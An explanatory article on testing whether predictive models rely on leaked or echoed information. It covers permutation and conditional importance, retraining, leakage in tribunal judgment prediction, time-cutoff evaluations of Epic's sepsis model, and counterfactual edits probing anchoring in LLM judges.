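Shuffling the rating produces many files that would rarely occur otherwise, such as an applicant with top grades and a superb essay but the lowest rating. The training data contained hardly any files like these, so the model's answers on them may be close to arbitrary. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model with fields for sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy field creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

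Correlation between fields can distort permutation importance, as a test on artificial data showed. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten fields plus a little noise, and the first five fields each had a weight of 1. When all the fields were independent, permutation importance ranked those five about equally. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked both above the other three, and often above a field with a weight of 1.2. The order stayed correct for linear regression, because a straight-line model fitted to these data extends correctly into regions where there are no cases.

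In a smaller experiment with a forest, the outcome depended only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ was closely correlated with $x_1$. Shuffling $x_2$ created cases with a low $x_1$ and a high $x_2$, far from any training case. For these cases, each tree predicted an average from one end of the training data or the other, so the forest's prediction changed with $x_2$ even though the outcome did not.

Ewald and colleagues construct an extreme case in which two identical fields are unrelated to the label and the model outputs the first minus the second. On real data the output is always zero. Shuffling the first field means the two no longer cancel, which raises the squared error from 1 to 3.

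*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) explains that shuffling a field breaks its link to the other fields as well as to the label, and either break can increase the loss. In the paper's simulations, fields correlated with influential ones received far too much importance.

How much this matters depends on what the score is used for. Hooker and Mentch want to learn which fields are connected with the outcome, so for them a high score for $x_2$ is wrong. An auditor wants to know whether the model's output depends on the rating. In both examples the output does depend on the shuffled field, although mostly for cases that never occur. A large drop after shuffling is therefore fair evidence that the model responds to the rating, but a poor estimate of how much the rating contributes on real files. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based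 variable importance measures under predictor correlation* similarly concludes that the application determines whether the extra importance of correlated fields counts as a bias.

*Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, a study of donor organs and survival after transplants, notes that shuffling can also cause the opposite error, making a field look unimportant when other combinations of fields supply the same information. If the files contain both the committee's rating and its chair's, a model may rely partly on each, and shuffling one leaves the other intact.

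### Redrawing the field given the others

The standard repair is to replace the rating with one that a similar applicant might have received. *Conditional permutation importance* uses the same formula, but draws $\tilde X_j$ from the distribution of the field given the others:

$$\tilde X_j \sim P(X_j \mid X_{-j}), \quad \text{independently of } Y \text{ given } X_{-j}$$

Strobl and colleagues did this by shuffling within groups. For each tree in a random forest, they divided the cases into cells using the tree's existing cut-points for other fields, then shuffled the suspect field only within each cell. An applicant with high grades would then swap ratings only with others who have high grades. They conditioned only on fields whose correlation with the suspect field was at least 0.2. Their method greatly reduced the excess importance of correlated fields but did not eliminate it. Debeer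 and Strobl (2020) later made the threshold adjustable in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*. Changing it moves the measure towards the conditional or the ordinary version.

Another method predicts the field from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors, and adds them back to the predictions. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that even this can produce values outside the possible range, the equivalent of a rating of 6.4. Their alternative is to convert each field to a normal distribution by rank, shuffle the errors there, and convert back, which keeps the results within the values in the data. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted fields are jointly normal. Real admissions files may not meet that condition.

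All this takes extra modelling. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) state in the subtitle of *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, the published version of the 2019 work, that variable importance "requires at least one more model". The extra model can be of the field given the other fields, or it can predict the label without the field.

There is a more serious difficulty for anyone looking for a leaked summary. Hooker and Mentch worked out what each procedure measures for a linear model with squared error. If $\beta$ is the model's weight on the rating, then in a large sample

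$$\text{shuffling} = 2\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j), \qquad \text{redrawing} = 2\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j \mid X_{-j}), \qquad \text{retraining} = \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j \mid X_{-j})$$

The factor of 2 appears when one random value replaces another, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw. A retrained model in effect uses its best guess of the rating instead of another draw, so the factor disappears.

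Suppose the grades and essay explain 81% of the variation in ratings, a correlation of 0.9. For the same model, redrawing the rating then gives an importance only 19% as large as shuffling it does. If the grades and essay determined the rating completely, redrawing would always return the original rating, so the importance would be zero even for a model that used only the rating. *Feature Importance* (2023) holds that the importance of a perfectly correlated field cannot be estimated.

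A committee writes its rating after reading the grades and the essay, so the rating should be strongly related to both. Conditional importance measures how much the model gains from information in the rating that the grades and essay don't provide. A low value is not evidence that the model uses the essays. Ordinary shuffling overstates reliance on a field like this, and redrawing it conditional on the other inputs can hide that reliance, so it makes sense to run both and compare the results.

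### Retraining when several fields carry the same information

Retraining avoids impossible files, since each model makes predictions only for the kind of case it was trained on. In the notation above, with $f_{-j}$ for the model trained without the field, the measure is

$$\text{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

The abbreviation stands for "leave one covariate out", a covariate being an input field.

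The measured effect of removing a field can be near zero even if the field predicts the label almost perfectly. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a label equal to one field, with a second field that is a slightly noisy copy of the first. The copy alone predicts the label very well, but removing it doesn't worsen the predictions. *iLOCO* (2025) observes that removing one of two near-identical fields makes almost no difference, because the other compensates, but removing both has a large effect. Hooker and Mentch regard removing fields jointly and retraining as the most reliable check they know of. The university would therefore delete the committee's rating, the chair's rating and the interview score together if they all summarize the same discussion.

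To connect reliance with recoverability, Fisher and colleagues take every model of a given type whose loss is within a small margin of a reference model's, and compute the lowest and highest reliance on the field among them. If even the lowest reliance is high, every accurate model of that type depends on the field. If the range is wide, some accurate model hardly uses the rating, and the university could look for it. For complicated models such as neural networks, nobody knows how to compute this range exactly.

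### The Employment Tribunal predictions

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) tests three of the four procedures on a single set of predictions. The predictions concern the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. One decision often settles several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages, and the team predicted whether each claim would end in a win, a loss or something else, such as an order for more evidence. A useful forecast would start from the forms that the two sides file before the hearing, but researchers can rarely get these, so the team used published decisions, which judges write once they know the result.

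The data covered 33,158 claims from 13,253 decisions. For each claim, the models received a short description (such as "discrimination due to age") and a summary of the facts, typically about 80 words or word fragments long. A language model wrote the summaries and was told to leave out the outcome, but the decisions' wording could still hint at it. Another language model, DeepSeek, labelled the 32,030 training claims. A human expert used the full decisions to label the 1,128 test claims, and no case had claims in both sets.

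The best model was a linear classifier that used the 5,000 most common three-word phrases and had a macro-F1 of 62.27 out of 100. DeepSeek scored 47 when asked for predictions directly and 54 with five examples in the prompt. Law PhD students who specialised in employment law scored about 51 using the same text.

The leak in this case consists of phrases scattered through the text, so the researchers first had to identify them. They asked DeepSeek whether each of the 5,000 phrases plausibly disclosed the outcome, openly or by implication, without showing it the classifier's weights. It flagged 200, including "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". The researchers then ran three tests.

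| Phrases in training | Phrases at test time | What the test measures | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | All 5,000 | Ordinary performance | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged | Only the 200 flagged | Sufficiency | 56.07 |
| All 5,000 | Flagged phrases masked | Reliance | 60.85 |
| Flagged phrases removed | Flagged phrases absent | Recoverability | 61.62 |

Watson and colleagues conclude that the flagged phrases are almost enough to make the predictions on their own, that the ordinary model depends on them, and that a model can still learn a useful signal without them. They also found that flagged phrases were more likely than others to have very large weights in the classifier.

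A model that always predicted a loss would have a macro-F1 of about 22, given the mix of outcomes in the whole dataset. In the sufficiency test, the flagged phrases, 4% of the total, cover about 84% of the distance from that score to the full model's. Masking them at test time lowers macro-F1 by only 1.42 points, less than 4% of that distance. The two results are compatible if other phrases carry the same information. For example, "the claimant failed to establish" contains three overlapping three-word phrases, and if the masking removes only "claimant failed to" from the classifier's inputs, "the claimant failed" and "failed to establish" may remain. The drop may also be small because a large weight on a rare phrase affects few claims. Still, a drop of 1.42 points is weak support for the team's statement that a model like this may be "relying heavily" on a small set of phrases.

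The drop also amounts to a small number of claims. On a test set of 1,128, losing 1.42 percentage points of accuracy would mean 16 claims, and the 0.65 points lost after retraining would mean about 7. The reported scores are macro-F1, which has a similar scale to accuracy but gives the rare "other" outcomes a third of the weight. If masking switched 60 predictions between right and wrong, chance alone would typically produce a net gain or loss of about 8. Watson and colleagues report no confidence intervals. A slight loss from masking is plausible, but the data can't show whether retraining recovers half of it, as the scores suggest, or all or none.

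### How good was the list of leaked phrases?

All three tests depend on DeepSeek's list. To check it, a law professor and a law PhD candidate independently judged 30 of the phrases without seeing DeepSeek's labels. DeepSeek had labeled ten of these as open leaks, ten as implied leaks and ten as not leaks. The two reviewers agreed with each other on 73% of the phrases. DeepSeek's labels matched the PhD candidate's on 67% and the professor's on 53%. A reviewer who called every phrase a leak would also have matched DeepSeek's labels on 67% (20 of the 30).

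Some of the flagged phrases seem not to leak the outcome. "Unauthorised deduction from" was among those that pointed most strongly to a win, but it is part of the name for claims about wages withheld by an employer. The worker knows the type of claim before the hearing, and some types may succeed more often than others, so part of the 56.07 score may reflect legitimate information. A useful control would have been a model trained on 200 equally common unflagged phrases. If it also scored in the fifties, the sufficiency result would be weak evidence of leakage.

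Any leaks that DeepSeek missed would affect the retrained model. Watson and colleagues argue that good coverage of the strongest cues matters more for their tests than a perfectly accurate list. But the experts saw only ten of the 4,800 phrases that DeepSeek had cleared, far too few to measure coverage. If 5% of the cleared phrases gave away the outcome, DeepSeek would have missed 240 leaks, more than the total number of phrases it flagged. The retrained model's 61.62 could therefore come from legitimate signals, unflagged leaks, or both. When the university deletes a single column, such as the committee's rating, it at least knows that the whole column is gone, though not whether other fields repeat it.

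### Comparing clean and leaky cases

Watson and colleagues also compared how classifiers did on test claims whose text revealed the outcome and on those whose text did not. Two annotators read each claim, and it counted as leaky if at least one of them marked it as revealing the outcome. This gave 289 leaky claims (25.6%) and 839 apparently clean ones. All but one of the standard classifiers did better on the leaky claims. The exception used single words instead of phrases and scored 0.01 lower on the leaky claims, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suggest that single words cannot capture a giveaway such as "judgment for claimant".

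This comparison needs no list of phrases and no changes to the text, so it avoids both DeepSeek's errors and the problem of unnatural cases. But the two groups may differ in other ways. If a summary mentions that a tribunal struck out a claim, the claim may have been hopeless and therefore easy to predict without the mention. The groups may also have different proportions of wins, losses and other outcomes, which affects macro-F1. With only 289 leaky claims, a gap of up to about 6 points could be due to chance.

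If leaky claims were merely easier, the single-word classifier should also have done better on them. It did not, which is some evidence against that explanation. A stronger check would be to score the retrained model on the two groups separately, but Watson and colleagues give only its overall score. If the gap between the groups shrank, the flagged phrases would be the likely cause. If it stayed the same, either the leaky claims are easier or the text has other leaks.

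The annotators were asked whether the text revealed the outcome explicitly, but DeepSeek's list also includes phrases that only imply it. A "clean" claim can therefore contain flagged phrases, which would make the gap smaller than the true effect of leakage.

None of these tests can replace using inputs that predate the decision. Watson and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Medvedeva and colleagues on the European Court of Human Rights, in which models performed worse when trained on documents that predated the judgment. They caution that such documents may lack relevant facts that emerge later, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

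## Testing a sepsis model before clinicians have acted

A hospital that buys a model from a software company often cannot mask a field and rerun the model, because the company keeps the model's workings private. The hospital can instead run a *time-cutoff test* using its timestamped logs of every model score and of clinicians' orders. For each patient, it finds the earliest time the suspected leak could exist, discards all scores from then on, and recalculates the model's accuracy from the remaining scores.

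The cutoff is easy to place for diagnosis codes added after discharge. It is harder to place for a clinician's suspicion, which appears in the record only as an order for a test or a drug. Such orders can be more informative than the test results. On average, patients with abnormal white blood cell counts have better three-year survival than patients with normal counts from blood taken in the middle of the night, presumably because a clinician was worried enough to order the test at that hour.

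Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) cited that comparison in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* and measured how well clinicians' actions alone predict outcomes. They trained neural networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals, using only demographics, details known at admission and the first day's billing charges, which list tests and drugs but no results. The AUROC for predicting death in hospital was 0.89, against 0.95 for a published model that had full records. For predicting stays of a week or more, it was 0.82 against 0.86. This is evidence that these limited inputs are enough to predict outcomes nearly as well as full records, but it doesn't show that a model with full records relies on them. The published model also came from different hospitals.

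Instead of discarding scores, evaluators can also move the outcome earlier. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts death just as clinicians disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care. If the outcome also includes first contact with palliative care, a prediction made when everyone at the bedside already expects the death no longer counts as a success.

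### Three cutoffs at one hospital

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early antibiotics save lives, so hospitals want to be warned of it. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, supplies a model for this purpose. The original version is a logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Emily Barey, a nursing director at Epic, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the model's 50 inputs include medication orders as well as vital signs and laboratory results.

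The label was also suspect because Epic had dated the onset of sepsis by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model therefore learned to predict clinicians' actions, partly from their other actions. In 2021, researchers at Michigan tested it against a definition of sepsis closer to the official ones. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

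Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then ran the time-cutoff test on 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%). The team treated four kinds of order as signs that clinicians had recognised sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests, which help to show how severe an infection is. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

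The team represented each stay by its highest score before the cutoff, because an alert goes off the first time the score reaches a threshold, which was 6 at Michigan. The precision and recall below are for that threshold.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

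Flagging patients at random would also give a precision of about 5%, since 4.9% had sepsis. Before clinicians had placed any of these orders, the alerts therefore gave essentially no information about who would develop it.

Kamran and colleagues also applied the cutoff to one kind of order at a time. The AUROC was 0.53 before blood cultures and 0.61 before fluids. It was 0.49 with the two diagnostic orders (cultures and lactate) combined and 0.55 with the two treatments combined. The team reads the large drop for cultures as a sign that the model draws on clinical intuition, since clinicians order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. The small drop for fluids is less informative than it looks because this cutoff removed hardly any scores for most patients. Only about 29% of the sepsis patients had an order for fluids, typically four minutes after they met the criteria.

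### Other reasons for the drop

A model can do worse at an earlier hour even if it doesn't rely on clinicians' orders, because the patient is less ill and the record contains less data. The typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the time of the first order, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria.

Kamran and colleagues checked this in two ways, first by dividing the sepsis patients into five groups by how many orders were on file when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse before treatment than before the sepsis criteria were met, so the drop in performance is not limited to patients with nearly empty records. But within each group, the later scores still drew on more data than the earlier ones. The drop also shrank as the amount of data rose, as it would if missing data were part of the cause.

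The second, more useful check was a simple baseline model that the team built from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. For predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, its AUROC was 0.60, about the same as the Epic model's 0.62. For predictions made before the first order, the baseline's AUROC fell by 0.09, to 0.51, even though it didn't use orders, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. The difference of 0.06 is the best available estimate of how much of the Epic model's AUROC came from the orders. The estimate is rough because nurses measure a patient more often when somebody is worried, so the baseline's inputs may also reflect some of that worry.

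Taking the highest score per stay causes another problem. Patients without sepsis never meet the criteria, so their scores run to discharge, a median of 86 hours after admission. Sepsis patients met the criteria after a median of 5 hours. Suppose a model produced pure noise, with every score independent of the last. If a sepsis patient has $m$ scores and another patient has $n$, any of them is equally likely to be the highest, so

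$$P(\text{sepsis patient has the higher maximum}) = \frac{m}{m+n}$$

With 5 hours of scores against 86, this is about 0.05. With all scores up to discharge, it is about 0.76, because sepsis patients stayed a median of 268 hours. Real scores change slowly, so the distortion must be far smaller, but it works in the same direction. It raises the first AUROC in the table and lowers the second. It presumably lowers the third as well, since the team gives order times only for patients with sepsis. This would explain how a model could score slightly below 0.5. The baseline model was scored over much the same windows, which is another reason to put more weight on the comparison between the models than on the fall from 0.87 to 0.47.

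Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, make the general argument that a cutoff changes which patients and scores are compared, so the size of a drop in performance cannot measure how much clinicians' judgement contributed. They add that an order is only a proxy for recognition. A doctor may have been worried for an hour before writing it, so the scores still reflect some suspicion. Or the order may come from a routine screening protocol, which makes the cutoff too early. They recommend repeating the test with several plausible proxies.

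The time-cutoff test is a weak measure of reliance, but it is much better at showing whether a model works at the time the hospital needs it. Whatever the mixture of causes, the original Epic model at Michigan did not work at that time.

### An echo can still be useful

In response to the Michigan results, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other studies of the same model had found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner.

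The second figure matches a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) assigned 598 emergency patients to standard care, either alone or with a flag in the record and a message to the emergency department's pharmacist. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for standard care alone. They also had more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks (24.1 against 22.5), and overall antibiotic use did not rise. Hospital Healthcare Europe reports that neither length of stay (p = 0.124) nor hospital mortality (p = 0.086) differed significantly, although Barey also credited the system with shorter stays.

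This is compatible with the Michigan result. After a doctor first suspects sepsis, someone in a busy department still has to order the antibiotic, prepare it and give it. An alert that only repeats the doctor's suspicion can still bring in a pharmacist who didn't know about it. The time-cutoff test does not measure this benefit, because it discards every score after the first order. The trial cannot show that the model added anything beyond the pharmacist's help. A third group, in which pharmacists received a message whenever a doctor ordered a lactate test, would have helped to settle that question.

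The 44% figure is weaker evidence because it comes from a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, which identified sepsis patients by billing codes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a hospital in the middle of a sepsis campaign may also diagnose a larger number of mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no additional patients survive.

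Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues accept that it is useful for a model to quantify a risk the clinician already suspects, but only as long as clinicians still form those suspicions themselves. They describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out, while the model still reports high risk because the test was ordered. The doctor may then order more tests to find the reason for the high score. A model that only repeats clinicians' suspicions can't help a patient whom nobody suspects of having the condition. In the 2021 validation at Michigan, the original model flagged 183 of 2,552 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, Healthcare Innovation reported. These are the patients the alert could most plausibly have helped. Finding them meant generating alerts on 18% of all hospital stays, according to the US heart and lung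 institute, NHLBI.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. Its inputs still include procedures and the medications a patient has received, so it may rely on what clinicians have already done.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest evaluation so far, covering 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The updated model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites using scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 using scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At Michigan, it fell from 0.82 to 0.80. The old model, which ran silently on the same patients, did worse than the updated one at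 every site with either time limit.

That is much better than the 0.47 of 2024, although the two studies differ in more than the model. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis every clinician missed counts as not having it. They also included patients who went home from the emergency department. These patients are easier to tell apart from sepsis patients and have only a few hours of scores that could set off a false alarm. The AUROC was highest at the two systems where the typical patient without sepsis left after about five hours. The alerts were also live, so they may have prompted some of the orders that later defined a case.

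Dutta and colleagues avoided the last problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They tested a locally trained version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals, where it had an AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3. Following Kamran and colleagues, they then dropped all scores after the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, and performance did not fall. This is only weak reassurance, because their version of Sepsis-3 already excluded scores after the culture or the antibiotics, so the extra cutoff removed almost nothing. Under the one definition whose timing does not depend on these orders, performance fell slightly.

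The cutoff at the first lactate order was a real test, and the model's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which is still well above chance. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance before recognition did not degrade significantly. They may be right about the model, because the cutoff seems to have changed the mix of patients. The area under the precision-recall curve, which rises when a larger share of patients have the condition, went up from 0.24 to 0.38. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 even without the cutoff, so losing the easy cases could account for a fall of this size.

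The method of scoring matters as much as the cutoff. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the revised model, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used only the highest score from each stay. When they tested every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, it was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Locally trained versions did better on tests of this kind, with an AUROC of 0.84 in Dutta and colleagues' study and between 0.75 and 0.85 in Wong and colleagues' study, which used a 12-hour horizon. Clinicians in Wong and colleagues' study would still have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within that time.

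The revised model probably detects some sepsis before clinicians act on it, which nobody could show for the original at Michigan. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether its alerts improve patient outcomes. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations were using the revised model in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the original.

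## Editing the field and watching the decision

Anyone who can run a model on cases of their own choosing can make a *counterfactual edit*, which changes one field of a case and leaves the rest as it was, and see whether the output changes. For example, they can remove the order for a blood culture from a patient's record and see whether a sepsis model scores the patient differently. A hospital that has only the model's logs cannot do this. The test requires no labels, retraining or access to the model's internals, so it suits language models that an organisation can only use through a supplier's interface.

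Suppose the university pastes each applicant's grades, essay and committee rating into a prompt and asks a language model for a fresh opinion on whether to make an offer. To test whether the model relies on the rating, the tester first finds every place where the file reveals it, since a comment such as "a clear 5" would remain after an edit to the rating field. The tester then chooses the replacement ratings instead of shuffling them, for example by changing every 5 to a 2 or by running each file with all six ratings. Everything else stays fixed, including the wording of the request, the order of the fields and the model's settings.

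The tester then runs each version several times, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model makes an offer with probability $p$ whatever the rating is, two calls disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% when $p$ is 0.5 and 18% when it is 0.9. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14.7% of one model's refund and insurance decisions changed when the same request was repeated. A tester who called that model once before an edit and once after it would see about that many changes even if the edit had no effect.

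Averaging over calls reduces this noise, but not any error that all the calls share. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading by language models, reports that repetition made scores more stable but no more accurate. It also reports that upgrading a model to a newer version shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, so it is safer to run the edited and unedited files together in mixed order than a month apart. The tester should also settle the details of the test in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) counts 2,430 ways to run a single test of whether a suggested number influences a model's estimate, and warns that such choices can lead to different conclusions.

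### Three measures

Let $s_i(a)$ be the model's average score for case $i$ when the field has the value $a$, and let $d_i(a)$ be its decision, such as the majority vote over the repeated calls. For an edit from $a$ to $b$ in $n$ cases,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[d_i(b) \neq d_i(a)]$$

$$\text{mean shift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(s_i(b) - s_i(a)\big)$$

$$\text{direction-following rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[(s_i(b) - s_i(a))(b - a) > 0\big]$$

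where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The direction-following rate is the share of cases in which the score moves the same way as the field.

Suppose the tester lowers the rating from 5 to 2 in 100 files, and 27 offers become rejections while 2 rejections become offers. The flip rate is 29%, but the number of offers falls by 25. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) applies the flip rate to pairs of job applicants. A model scores each résumé separately, and a flip occurs when the two applicants' ranking changes.

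The flip rate misses changes that don't cross the decision threshold. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) describes a record that mentioned a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Deleting the mention lowered a Qwen model's margin in favour of that diagnosis by 9.50 but left the diagnosis in first place. The same edit lowered BioMistral's margin by 6.13 and changed its diagnosis, so only BioMistral's result counts as a flip.

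Measures of how closely a model follows a field also need a baseline. If a model ignores the rating and its scores just fluctuate, they will still move in the expected direction about half the time. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, asked language models to grade 98 research papers from 1 to 4 and supplied each of the four scores in turn as guidance. The final score matched the supplied one in 31.89% of cases. A model that ignored the guidance and gave each paper the same score every time would match it in 25%, so there was very little copying. The guidance still had some influence, since the supplied and final scores had a correlation of 0.32.

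### Presence and value

Comparing a rating of 5 with a rating of 2 shows the effect of the rating's value. It cannot show whether having any rating in the file changes the model's decisions, for example by making it stricter with everyone. That takes three versions of each file: one without the rating line, one with the line but no information in it, and one with a rating. The total effect then splits into two parts:

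$$\bar s_{\text{value}} - \bar s_{\text{absent}} = (\bar s_{\text{blank}} - \bar s_{\text{absent}}) + (\bar s_{\text{value}} - \bar s_{\text{blank}})$$

The first part is the effect of the field's presence, and the second is the effect of its content. An uninformative filler can be hard to find. For instance, the model can infer from "Not yet assigned" that the committee hasn't met. Yao and colleagues used a database lookup to give their model similar past cases, and their control was a lookup that returned none.

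*Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) tested how well six models found language errors in 123 short passages. Changing the number of errors stated in the prompt affected the models' counts much more than saying only that errors were present. Telling GPT-5.4 that a passage contained errors, without saying how many, raised its count by 0.6 on average. Changing the stated number from two below the truth to two above it raised its count by 3.3. For the four GPT and Claude models, the count moved by 82–94% of the change in the stated number, while the two Gemini models barely reacted. The prompt presented the number as a fact, so the models may have been following instructions.

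The stated number also made the models look better than they were. In a second test on 83 passages, stating the true number raised a score based on the count by 0.22 on average, but a score based on the actual corrections by only 0.04.

### An earlier judge's score

Companies increasingly use language models as judges that grade other models' answers and send weak ones back for revision. The earlier score can remain in the prompt when the judge grades the revised answer. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how that earlier score affects the new one.

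The researchers used GPT-5.2 to write 20 competent but unexceptional answers, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight other models graded the answers from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4, using three versions of the prompt. The first gave no history, and the second described the answer as a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. Because the prior score was random and the answers were the same in every version, it carried no information about their quality. Each model graded each answer 100 times per version at each of four randomness settings. This made 192,000 calls, and 185,271 of them produced a usable score.

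The table compares the third version with the first.

| Judge | Change in mean score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

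For the first seven models, the 95% interval for the change in score lies entirely below zero, though only just for Gemma and Llama-3.3-70B. The increases in pass rate for the last two models could be due to chance. Gemma's average score hardly moved, yet its pass rate fell by almost 6 points, presumably because many of its scores were close to 4.

The huge number of calls gives a precise estimate of the effect on these 20 answers, but 20 answers are a small sample for predicting the effect on others. The effect was much weaker for code review (−0.05 on average) than for the other three kinds of task (about −0.3). Because scores near the top of the scale have little room to rise, Kapetanovic and colleagues checked the 60 combinations of model and answer that averaged between 3 and 4.5 in the version without history. The score fell in 50 of them.

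The team tested whether the size of the prior score mattered, using a creative-writing answer on which GPT-4.1 had reacted strongly. The average score was 5.00 without history, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with a prior score. The probability that GPT-4.1's score began with a 5 dropped from 93% to practically zero, whether the prior score was 1, 2, 3 or 3.9. A tester who compared only prior scores of 1 and 3.9 would have seen no change in that first digit and could have wrongly concluded that the field had no effect.

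Of three Llama models the team examined in the same way, only the smallest showed this pattern, and only partly. GPT-4.1 did respond to the value on a summarisation task, where its score rose by about 0.27 for each additional point of prior score.

The researchers used that summarisation task to test a warning to disregard prior scores and revision history. With the warning, the value of the prior score no longer affected the average, but including a history still lowered it by 0.457, slightly more than the 0.429 without the warning. Varying only the value would have suggested that the warning worked. Looking only at prompts with a prior score would have suggested the same, because the warning raised their average from 3.82 to 4.04, just over the pass mark. But the warning also raised the average without history, from 4.25 to 4.50, so the gap remained.

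Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.633. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found something similar when judges compared two summaries written by the same model but given different source labels. Structured reasoning moved every judge further towards the label it favoured.

None of this isolates the effect of the number, because the third version of the prompt also added an attempt number and changed the layout. The difference between the second and third versions combines the effects of all three changes. Kapetanovic and colleagues say that separating these effects would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number. A company that only wants independent scores can remove the whole block without knowing which part is responsible.

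### The same test on real decisions

The team also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. Human reviewers had assigned each case to one of three classes, and an older classifier had got 219 right and 222 wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the 222 errors when it saw no history and 51 when a note told it that this was a revision. When it also saw the old label, it corrected only 25, 48% fewer than with no history.

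For the 219 cases that the classifier had got right, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label instead. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these cases correctly on its own, and it switched to the wrong label in 17 of the 167 (10.2%). The warning helped on this task, reducing the share that switched to 4.3%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt contained the wrong label. A warning's effect on one task is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

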